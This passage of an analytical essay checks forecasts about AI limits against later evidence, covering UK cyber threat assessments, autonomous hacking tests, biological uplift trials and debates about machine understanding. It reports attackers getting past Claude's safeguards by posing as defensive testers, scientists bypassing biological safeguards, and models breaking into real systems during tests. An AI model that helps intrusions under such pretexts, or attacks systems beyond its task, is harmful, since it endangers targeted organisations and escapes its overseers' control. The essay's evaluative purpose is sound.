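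Its forecast about "more advanced" uses covered only the eleven months to the end of 2024, and it seems to have held. The nearest thing to a counterexample came in November 2024, when Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Google was using the agent for defence, so the finding doesn't contradict a forecast about attackers, but it suggests that at least one advanced use was feasible.

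Throughout the assessment, the NCSC also assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", meaning an advanced system with a transformative impact on society. This makes the percentages harder to use. Suppose a breakthrough had a 10% chance of happening and would certainly have led to advanced attacks. If the chance of advanced attacks without a breakthrough was 30%, the overall chance was 0.9 × 30% + 10% = 37%, which is above the range for "unlikely". The NCSC advised readers to keep the assumption under review, but didn't say how likely it was to be wrong.

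The best evidence against the ratings for lateral movement comes from an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, within the two-year period. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). The group used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and broke into a few. It got around the safeguards partly by telling the model that it was doing defensive testing for a security company. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, including lateral movement, while people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. The group mostly used ordinary, widely available hacking tools.

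Anthropic is the only source for these figures. Some security researchers complained that it had published too few technical details for others to check them, and a percentage of "the work" is hard to measure. If Anthropic's account is broadly right, "minimal uplift" was probably too low an estimate. This remains uncertain because uplift depends on what the attackers could have done without AI, and a skilled state group could have done all of this by hand, only more slowly.

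### Automated attacks since May 2025

By May 2025 the NCSC thought it highly likely that the most significant AI development would be in finding and exploiting software flaws, an area where it had expected only limited uplift sixteen months earlier. The later judgement looks right. In November 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, whom Martin quotes, said that the maintainers of Linux had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month.

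The sentence about skilled attackers staying in the loop fitted the espionage campaign well. People chose the targets and made the main decisions. They also had good reason to check the model's work, because Claude sometimes invented login details or reported public information as secret. Anthropic called such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Nobody had meant the models to attack these systems, and in most cases they got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Anthropic described four of its own cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration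 had connected the models to the internet. These incidents are evidence that a model can break into some real systems without a person guiding it. They are weaker evidence about advanced attacks, because most of the systems had easy ways in.

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using software that lets AI agents operate hacking tools, which security professionals had built for authorised testing. They ran it on cheap open models or bought access from illegal resellers. The FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one of these programs, which was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October.

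The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses these agents exploited were new, and that their tools gave them no capability a typical attacker would lack. It still described the agents as an uplift because they worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They were also noisy, so defenders could detect them easily, but the NCSC warned that later versions might be stealthier.

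The strongest evidence about what AI can do without people comes from simulated network attacks built by the AI Security Institute (AISI). In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks in consultation with the NCSC. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the hardest of these without human help, although it had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

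According to KBY Technologies, the newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all twelve runs, at a median cost of $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven runs that finished. Twelve successes in twelve runs suggest a high success rate but don't prove a perfect one, since a model that succeeded 78% of the time would succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time. A third OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. All three models came out between July and November 2026, so a claim that AI could not do the task, based on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, would have held for a few months at most.

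AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking to learn what they were capable of. The network had no security team watching it, no real users and no cloud systems, and it was smaller than most company networks, so the test could not show whether a model would avoid detection or keep its access in a live network. A misconfiguration also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, though no login details. The NCSC said the results did not prove that AI could "reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", since better elicitation might get more out of the same models.

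### Is a fully automated advanced attack on record?

The event in the NCSC's forecast would count as a real attack only if a hostile actor used AI against a real target, without skilled people guiding it, and with more than basic methods. Each known case lacks at least one of these conditions, or lacks public evidence of it.

| Case | Target | Who was behind it | People's part | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
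| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Real organisations | State-sponsored group | Several decisions in each operation | Mostly ordinary tools |
| Incidents during testing, 2026 | Real systems | Companies' own tests | Testers set the task but did not intend the break-in | Mostly basic |
| Agent-driven attacks, from September 2026 | Real organisations | Criminals and state-sponsored groups | Not publicly known | Known weaknesses |
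| Zero Energy test, 2026 | Simulated network with no defenders | AISI | No help during the attack | A complex route that the models found themselves |

The agent-driven attacks come closest to being advanced attacks that ran without human help. Some of them may well have run from start to finish on their own, but it would be hard to call them advanced because they relied on known weaknesses. There could also be cases that nobody has detected or that governments have kept secret.

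The forecast's wording is also ambiguous. The NCSC wrote that the "development" of fully automated advanced attacks was unlikely. An official would probably take this to mean that hostile actors were unlikely to carry out such attacks, but it could also mean that nobody was likely to build a system capable of one. On the second reading, the Zero Energy result was arguably the event the NCSC had called unlikely, depending on how much an attack must achieve to count as advanced. On either reading, one such event would not prove the forecast wrong, because the forecast gave a likelihood and did not rule the event out.

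The next sentence has no such qualification. If skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop", no AI system should be able to do without them. In the test, two systems did, on a network that follows many of the recommended security practices. The NCSC could reasonably reply that it was writing about real operations, where attackers have to deal with defenders, but the sentence didn't include that condition.

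### Attackers still use known weaknesses

The NCSC's most successful judgement was about attackers' methods. In May 2025 it said AI was highly likely to increase the volume and impact of attacks by improving existing techniques instead of creating new ones. According to Insurance Times, its annual review of October 2025 reached the same conclusion about attacks up to then. A year later most successful attacks still used known flaws, stolen credentials or deception. Constantin (2026) reports in *NCSC annual review* that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of valid accounts.

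This evidence is weakened because the NCSC is assessing its own forecast and because investigators may recognise a familiar method more easily than an unfamiliar one. But the finding is plausible, because attackers have little reason to invent new methods while the old ones work. However, it is poor evidence of what AI can do. During the Zero Energy test, the two successful models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier networks. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) notes that AI had recently helped find two critical flaws in a programming language used by 70% of websites. The continued use of old methods therefore reflects attackers' choices and defenders' neglect, both of which could change quickly.

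### "Not years, it is months"

Confident warnings need the same scrutiny as confident denials. On 22 June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued what Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) calls a rare joint statement. They warned that AI would fundamentally transform both attack and defence, and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." That forecast has no stated probability either, and "fundamentally transform" is at least as vague as "advanced".

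Part of the warning came true almost at once. Over the following months, software makers issued patches at record rates, largely because AI was finding so many flaws. But Martin reported in September that attacks had not risen comparably, and on 3 November the NCSC still saw no such rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, it announced the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

The two November statements can both be true. The number of attacks using AI can climb steeply from a low level while total exploitation grows far more slowly than the number of known flaws. The annual review also covered the year to 31 August, before the rise began in September. The NCSC gave no figure for the rise, so it is hard to tell whether attacks have been transformed or have only become more frequent. So far the Five Eyes agencies seem right about the speed of change, but their claim about its size seems unproven.

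### The forecasts to 2028

The 2026 annual review contains bolder forecasts of harm than the earlier assessments. The NCSC thinks it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. In June, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC had used the weaker term "likely" for the use of AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. The two forecasts cover different events, so the change of term doesn't mean that the NCSC raised its estimate.

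News reports misreported the probabilities. ABC News's headline on an Associated Press story said the UK "will face" AI attacks on its critical infrastructure, a certainty the NCSC never expressed. The story itself said the UK "will likely face" them, which on the yardstick means 55 to 75% rather than the NCSC's 80 to 90%.

The NCSC's annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), calls it unlikely that AI will fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors, but states flatly that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they control the systems under attack. Weeks earlier, Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, had argued that AI was likely to favour attackers, at least in the short term. Both judgements could be right over different periods, and the NCSC warned that defenders would need investment and clear direction to keep their advantage.

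Within a month of the review, the test result had changed the NCSC's advice. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, a post by Peter Haigh. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of its basic standards. "Possible" is not a yardstick term, and "perhaps likely" is hard to convert into a percentage. The NCSC also expected open models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, to reach a comparable level during 2027.

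A trade report from KBY Technologies and fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* both say that the NCSC now considers cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. The advice is for organisations reviewing their own risks, but some of them will have relied on the NCSC's May 2025 assessment. A company that left a system exposed because it expected every advanced attack to need a skilled person should now reconsider that decision.

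## How did assessments of biological risk judge what AI could not do?

Researchers have tested some of the claims about biological risk on people, which is an advantage over the British cyber forecasts. In a typical trial, one group uses an AI system and the internet while another has only the internet. The difference between their results is the uplift, or how much better people do a task with AI than with the other resources available to them. The first trials found no clear uplift, but they were too small to rule out a substantial one. In 2025 AI designed working viruses of a very simple kind, six months after an official American report seemed to say it couldn't. AI also reached a virology test score that most experts had not expected before 2030. The claim that AI would not enable novices to do difficult laboratory work has held up best, although the main evidence for it is based on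 models from mid-2025.

### Two trials from January 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study, tested whether chatbots helped people plan a biological attack. Twelve teams of three researchers worked on four fictional scenarios, with three teams on each. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while the other two also had a language model from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, and each person could work on it for up to 80 hours.

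Eight experts then scored each plan from 1 to 9, four of them for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility. The overall score was the geometric mean of the two feasibility scores (the square root of their product). This penalises plans with uneven scores, so a plan that scores 5 and 1 gets 2.2, while one that scores 3 and 3 gets 3.

The teams with a model did slightly worse, averaging 3.30 against 3.52 for the internet-only teams. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if the models had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. No plan scored in the scale's satisfactory range. Mouton and colleagues wrote that planning such an attack "currently lies beyond their capability frontier as assistive tools". RAND circulated an abstract with a blunter claim, that the models "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack". But the trial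 measured only the quality of written plans, and the risk of an attack also depends on laboratory work and on how many people want to try.

In the same month, OpenAI published its own trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Of the 100 participants, half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone worked alone on five research tasks for up to five hours, and graders who didn't know who had used the model scored the answers out of 10.

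Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. For completeness, the differences were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 "provides at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. The experts used a version of the model that didn't refuse dangerous questions, whereas the students used the ordinary version, so the trial can't show whether experts benefit more than students.

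### What "no significant difference" leaves open

A result is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one like it. A result that is not significant can mean that there is no effect, or that the trial was too small to detect one. To tell these apart, a reader needs to know the range of effects that fit the data.

The RAND figures give a rough estimate of that range. The difference of −0.22 points had a standard error of about 0.45, which with twelve teams gives a 95% confidence interval from about −1.2 to +0.8. The trial therefore couldn't rule out that the models made the plans a good deal worse, or that they raised the average from 3.5 to about 4.3. Mouton and colleagues wrote that they could detect only changes of about one point, and that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

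The teams differed a lot, which made a small effect harder to find. Mouton and colleagues added three teams with different backgrounds and gave each a model. Two had little experience of biology or language models, and they came last and third from last among the fifteen teams. The other team was skilled at getting around safeguards and came first, though fewer experts scored its plan and its members relied mainly on published papers. The researchers concluded that who was on a team probably mattered much more than whether it had a model.

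Refusals also affected the result. One of the two models declined so many questions that the teams using it went back to searching the web. This is useful for judging a product with its safeguards on, but it is little evidence of what the model could have done without them. The researchers did not test models without safeguards or models further trained for the task.

OpenAI ran a larger trial but made many comparisons. If researchers test twenty differences at the usual 5% threshold, they should expect about one false alarm even if no real differences exist. OpenAI therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. According to a footnote, the difference in accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only total accuracy. The result of "not significant" therefore depended partly on how many comparisons OpenAI made. This doesn't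 prove that GPT-4 helped, since anyone who picks the test after seeing the data can often find a significant result.

The phrase "at most a mild uplift" is therefore too strong. OpenAI acknowledged that the trial could detect only very large effects, so the data could not rule out a moderate one. It also noted that the usual statistical methods guard against false alarms, while in most safety testing a missed effect may do far more harm. For an official, the top of the confidence interval is often more useful than the p-value, because it gives the largest uplift that the trial failed to rule out.

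### Viruses designed by AI

Those trials concerned chatbots. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a March 2025 report by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, examined specialised tools that design biological molecules. It reported that these tools could already design toxins and other simple molecules. But its summary stated that no tool then available could "design a virus de novo", and that no known biological datasets could train one to do so.

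Six months later, Samuel King, Brian Hie and their colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that AI had designed working bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. McCarty points out in *AI-Designed Phages* that until then there had been little evidence that AI could design a viable genome. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) appeared in *Science* in August 2026. The team used Evo 1 and Evo 2, language models trained on DNA, and took a well-studied natural phage called ΦX174 as their template. Of the 285 designs they built and tested, 16 (5.6%) worked.

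Those successes are unlikely to be due to luck. King and colleagues used earlier experiments on random mutations in ΦX174 to estimate that only 2.3% of genomes with up to 25 protein-changing mutations would survive, and almost none with more. Three of their five designs with up to 25 such mutations worked, as did 11 of the 42 with 25 to 50. These are small numbers, but the gap between the estimated and observed survival rates is large enough to suggest that the models had learned which changes a phage can tolerate.

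Whether this result contradicts the committee depends on what "de novo" means, which the summary of the National Academies report doesn't define. A later chapter describes de novo design as working without an existing example. By that definition, the result doesn't contradict the committee, because the researchers started from ΦX174. The 16 phages were also 93.2% to 98.8% similar to their nearest natural relatives. But an official who read only the summary might reasonably have taken "design a virus de novo" to mean designing a new one, and at least one of the phages was new by definitions that count a phage less than 95% similar to any known phage as a new species.

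| Committee's statement in March 2025 | Effect of the phage result |
|---|---|
| No available tool can design a virus de novo | Not contradicted if "de novo" means without an example, though it comes close |
| AI has not overcome any hurdle in biological design beyond designing molecules | No longer true |
| Designing replicating viruses with protein design models is far beyond existing tools | Not tested, because Evo works on whole genomes |
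| Tools cannot be used to design and build transmissible agents with epidemic or pandemic potential | Not contradicted, because these phages infect only bacteria |

The committee was describing the tools of early 2025, so a result from a newer tool would not have contradicted it. But 12 of the 16 working phages came from Evo 1, which dates from 2024. King and colleagues had to train Evo 1 further and build other software around it before it could design them. The committee was right about the unmodified tool available that March, but much of the ability was within reach of a skilled team that put in the effort.

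The last statement in the table is the committee's formal conclusion, and it has held up. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* makes the same distinction, saying the study shows that AI can help design complete viral genomes but not that it can design a pandemic virus. The committee argued that designing a dangerous human virus would take data linking genetic sequences to traits such as how easily a virus spreads, and that such data are scarce. The phage study did not test this argument, because the researchers needed only designs that could infect and kill a laboratory bacterium. It is also hard to say how long the gap will last. Berke, an expert quoted by Scientific American, said of virus design, "We don't have a great sense of how that capability curve is progressing."

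The committee also recommended that the US government decide in advance what to do if particular capabilities appeared, which didn't depend on getting the forecast right. For example, it said officials should assess the risk of weapons development if AI models could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus". It's debatable whether one success in eighteen is predictable, but as many as 46% of the designs closest to natural phages worked, which seems close enough to justify the assessment.

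Advice to Congress has changed less. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (November 2026) told members that AI-generated designs "may not be viable" and that someone would have to make and test them. Both points are correct, since 269 of the 285 phage designs failed, but a legislator would also want to know that 16 succeeded. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University stressed the successes in a commentary quoted by Common Dreams: "The ability to compose viral genomes using generative AI now exists".

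### The argument over hands-on skill

Many assessments have relied on a different limit, the tacit knowledge that laboratory work requires. This is skill that people gain through practice and can't easily put into words, such as recognising by eye that cells are unhealthy. MITRE (2024), a non-profit that runs research centres for the American government, wrote in October that a lack of tacit knowledge, resources and equipment "will hinder AI-enabled biotechnology work for most entities". If this is right, beginners will fail even if a chatbot gives them every published protocol.

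*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a 2025 RAND paper by Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, disputed this reasoning. Brent and McKelvey argued that safety assessments had underestimated the risk, partly by assuming that weapons development depends on tacit knowledge. They cited people who had done complex technical work without formal training, including the Norwegian terrorist who made his own explosives in 2011, and noted that scientists had already written down much of what pathogen work involves. They then listed the elements such a project would need to succeed and checked whether three models from 2024 could explain them. They concluded that the models could accurately guide a user through recreating a known virus.

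Brent and McKelvey's conclusion was almost the opposite of what Mouton and colleagues had published at RAND seventeen months earlier, but the two teams tested different things. Mouton and colleagues compared plans made with and without a model. Brent and McKelvey checked whether a model's instructions were accurate, without an internet-only group for comparison. Accurate instructions can still add little to what a determined person could find elsewhere.

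The main weakness of their argument is that nobody tried to follow the instructions. Experts can judge whether a protocol is correct on paper, but only a trial can show whether a beginner could carry it out. The comparison with explosives is also imperfect, because living cells are more variable than chemicals and a novice may not notice when something has gone wrong. Historical research also supports the older view. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied the Soviet and American weapons programmes and argued that know-how passed mainly between people who worked together. Even well-funded teams of trained scientists struggled when secrecy or poor management kept them apart.

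The best-known case of a terrorist group seeking a biological weapon can support either side. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried to make botulinum toxin into a weapon, and Mouton and colleagues attribute its failure to a poor understanding of the bacterium. Those who emphasize tacit knowledge would say the cult lacked practical skill. Brent and McKelvey could answer that it lacked the kind of knowledge a good chatbot might now supply.

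They also complained that tests focus on beginners and overlook people who already have some skill, who would need less help and might make better use of it. Some evidence suggests that such people want AI's help. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that some users, whom it described as "working scientists", had got around its biological safeguards. Anthropic did not say that these users meant harm.

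### A virology test that experts thought was years away

In April 2025 the non-profit SecureBio and its partners published the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. The questions are meant to cover knowledge that is hard to find in textbooks, so they bear on the dispute about tacit knowledge. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts.

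*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records on other subjects. It asked them when an AI system would match a top team of virologists on this test. Most of the experts expected this to happen after 2030. The institute and SecureBio later found that o3 had already matched the top team in April 2025, within a few months of the survey.

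This forecast was good in one respect, because it named a task, a standard and a date, so people could check it and see that it was wrong. The experts may not have been able to find out easily how well existing models did, as the test was still unpublished. They may also have assumed that AI would be much worse at practical troubleshooting than at recalling facts, as people would expect from the emphasis on tacit knowledge.

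The same experts put the annual chance of a human-caused pandemic with more than 100,000 deaths at a median of 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. If those chances stayed constant for a decade, the chance of at least one such pandemic would be about 3% and 14%. With safeguards on models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the median estimate fell to 0.4% a year. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that OpenAI was soon treating one of its products as having "High capability in the biological domain".

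These estimates are hard to check because such pandemics are rare. If the experts were wrong only about the date, their reasoning implies that the danger is already about five times higher than it was. But they may also have overestimated how much a high score on the test adds to the danger, because answering questions about laboratory problems is not the same as solving them at a bench.

### Novices in the laboratory

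Hong and colleagues tried to measure that gap in a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave about half of them access to leading language models. The others had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus in a laboratory. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, so they could not choose a favourable one afterwards.

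That measure was completion of the workflow, and AI made no visible difference to it. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). This is the best direct evidence for the view that good answers don't make a novice competent. It is also evidence against the inference from the virology test that chatbots had already removed the need for laboratory skill.

Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real effect on completion. If AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial this size would have produced a significant result only about a quarter of the time. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on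 a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They concluded that AI gave a modest benefit and did not substantially help novices complete the whole procedure.

A second trial published that month used only computer-based tasks and found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology problems to solve with or without language models. Those with models were about 4.2 times as accurate. On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with models did better than experts with only the internet.

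The two trials had different participants and tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable. Even so, the uplift was fourfold on questions and at most modest in the laboratory, which is roughly what the older view of tacit knowledge would predict. Another explanation is that novices are bad at using the models. In the second trial, the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so people must sometimes have ignored or spoiled a correct answer. If that was a large part of the problem in the laboratory too, better training or a more helpful product could increase the uplift without improving the underlying model.

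### From answers to laboratory work

Even before these trials, there was good reason to think that information was not the main obstacle. In 2024, OpenAI's researchers were surprised by how much dangerous material was available online. Yet Mouton and colleagues counted only 36 biological attacks in a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over fifty years, or about one in 5,800. OpenAI inferred that a lack of laboratory access and expertise was more likely to be holding attackers back. This is plausible, but the number of attacks also depends on how many people want to carry one out, which nobody knows.

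Most tests of whether AI helps with laboratory work have used models that are now old. Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024), in *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, described work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where researchers were assessing how GPT-4o could help people with standard tasks such as growing cells. The trial by Hong and colleagues used newer models, but they were more than a year old by December 2026. Later models may give clearer advice or notice more of a beginner's mistakes, but a trial from 2025 can't show whether they do.

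King and colleagues, experienced scientists with a well-equipped laboratory, built 285 of the 302 phage genomes they had selected. Their success shows that AI can contribute a design that such a team could not easily have produced by itself, but not that people without their training and equipment could have turned the design into a virus.

Laboratory automation could eventually matter more than advice from AI models. The National Academies committee wrote that the capabilities of biological AI models do not affect the bottleneck in physical production, although it allowed that better automated laboratories might reduce it. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed about 36,000 small experiments for a robotic laboratory and had cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. People still prepared and loaded the materials, and the task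 was harmless and well suited to robots. Growing and handling viruses involves steps that are harder to automate, and there seems to be no public trial of whether novices could complete them with a current model and a robotic laboratory.

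## Does a verdict about understanding tell us what a system can do?

The cyber and biological assessments were based mostly on tests, past attacks or laboratory experience. Other people deny that AI can do something because they think it doesn't understand anything. This is a verdict about understanding, a judgement on whether a system truly understands, reasons or thinks, rather than on which tasks it completes. Such a verdict can be right without helping an official predict what the system can do. It supports a prediction only if the task requires understanding. In several well-known cases, AI systems did the task while people still disagreed about whether they understood it.

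The full argument usually has three steps, each of which needs a further premise: the system only predicts text, so it doesn't understand, so it can't do the task, so the risk isn't real.

| Step | Premise it needs |
|---|---|
| It only predicts text, so it does not understand | Text alone cannot give a system understanding, and this system has learned from nothing else |
| It does not understand, so it cannot do the task | Nothing can do this task without understanding, in the same sense of the word |
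| It cannot do the task, so the risk is not real | The harm depends on the system doing this task, and no person or other program can do it instead |

The premise about text no longer describes most leading systems, because developers also train them on images, on people's ratings of their answers and on whether the code they write works. The premise about the task is a bigger problem, because "understanding" can change meaning partway through the argument. Someone may show that a system lacks understanding in a philosophical sense and then assume that it lacks the practical skill the task requires.

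### Turing and Searle

Alan Turing answered an early version of the argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), under the heading "Arguments from Various Disabilities". Critics granted that machines could do everything mentioned so far, but insisted that no machine would ever do X. His examples of X included using words properly, learning from experience, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new. Turing noted that critics seldom supported these claims. He thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, most of which served one narrow purpose and had very little memory.

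Turing also suspected that some of these critics were really talking about consciousness. If someone described a method by which a machine could do X, these critics would dismiss the method as "really rather base" because it was mechanical. No success by the machine would change their minds, so they aren't predicting that it will fail.

Turing's forecast was too optimistic. He expected that by about 2000, an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling a machine from a person after five minutes of typed conversation. No program is known to have met that standard by then. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported five-minute tests in which people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a character.

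The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), is the best-known argument that a computer program doesn't understand. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese symbols and rules in English for matching them. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he answers by following the rules. He assumes the rules are so good that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. He still knows no Chinese, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

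One common reply to Searle is that the whole system, including the rules, might understand Chinese even if the man doesn't. A risk assessor doesn't need to settle this dispute, because Searle assumes from the start that the system performs perfectly. If the people outside asked how to break into a computer network, the answers would be as useful as those of a Chinese-speaking expert.

### Learning meaning from text

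*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. It defines meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent, roughly what a speaker wants to get across by using it. Understanding an expression means working out *i* from *e*. A system trained only on text sees expressions but never intents, so it can't learn how the two are paired, however much text it sees.

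Bender and Koller's main illustration is a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. The octopus knows no English but learns to predict one person's replies, then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. Bender and Koller think it could manage small talk. But they think that if the other islander sent instructions for a coconut catapult, it could offer only vague praise, because it has never connected the word "coconut" with a coconut. They also think it could not help her if she asked how to fight off a bear with some sticks.

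As Bowman pointed out, the argument implies nothing about tasks that take place entirely in language. Bender and Koller come close to conceding this about translation. They accept that if systems trained on separate collections of text in two languages learned to translate accurately enough, it might follow that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. They also say their argument doesn't apply to systems that learn from photographs or from data in which people have marked how pieces of text are related.

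But Bender and Koller do predict failure in places. In an appendix, they asked GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to complete "Three plus five equals", and none of its five attempts gave the right answer. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

This prediction about what a system couldn't do had failed before the paper appeared at a July 2020 conference. In May, OpenAI had described GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text. With some worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and about 80% of three-digit additions. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit sums and found only 17, so simple copying can't explain most of the correct answers. The prediction failed because addition didn't require linking "three" to anything outside language. The argument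 about meaning may still be sound, since GPT-3 may have learned to add without that link.

Bowman found that other researchers had also applied Bender and Koller's argument too broadly. One paper cited it as if it were a finding about how well particular models perform. Another cited it to justify a new training technique, but the technique still used only text, so it could not have solved the problem that Bender and Koller described.

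### "Stochastic parrots"

Bender, Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of ever larger language models. They wrote there that a language model's text is not grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. The claim about a model of the world goes further than Bender and Koller's 2020 argument because it concerns what is inside the system. Bowman had noted that a translation program could have a rich internal model of the world, built from language alone, and still lack "meaning" in Bender and Koller's sense.

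Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, goes through the passage line by line and largely defends it. He writes that access to live data may make a chatbot more useful, for example by letting it look up whether a train has left the station, but "at the level of meaning, I don't think it changes much". This position is consistent, but it also shows why the verdict is of little use to a risk assessor. The verdict stays the same even when a system becomes able to answer a question it couldn't answer before.

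Bender has sometimes drawn a conclusion about performance. In a lecture at Harvey Mudd College, reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared the model to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. If she meant that models answer no better than a random device, GPT-3's accuracy at three-digit addition had already shown this to be false, because random guesses would almost never be right. She may have meant that a model's correct answers are a kind of accident because nothing in it aims at the truth. But that would leave open how often the model is right, and it could still be right 97% of the time.

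Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, restates the case more broadly. She argues that "artificial intelligence" has never named a coherent set of technologies, that researchers' claims to have achieved general "natural language understanding" are unsupported, and that the systems that play chess, predict the shapes of proteins and translate languages are separate and "purpose-built". Her argument is a useful warning to officials who write "AI" without naming a system. That last description fits specialised programs much better than it fits large language models, which handle many kinds of task.

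Some critics who still compare language models to parrots don't use the comparison to deny that the models work. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, say the issue is "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost". Someone could accept every result in a capability test and still share their concern about what people lose when they let a machine think for them.

### Winograd schemas

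Researchers have sometimes built tests on the premise that a task requires understanding. One such test uses Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Hector Levesque, who proposed the test, and his colleagues argued that tricks based on word order would not work and that doing better than guessing "requires subjects to figure out what is going on".

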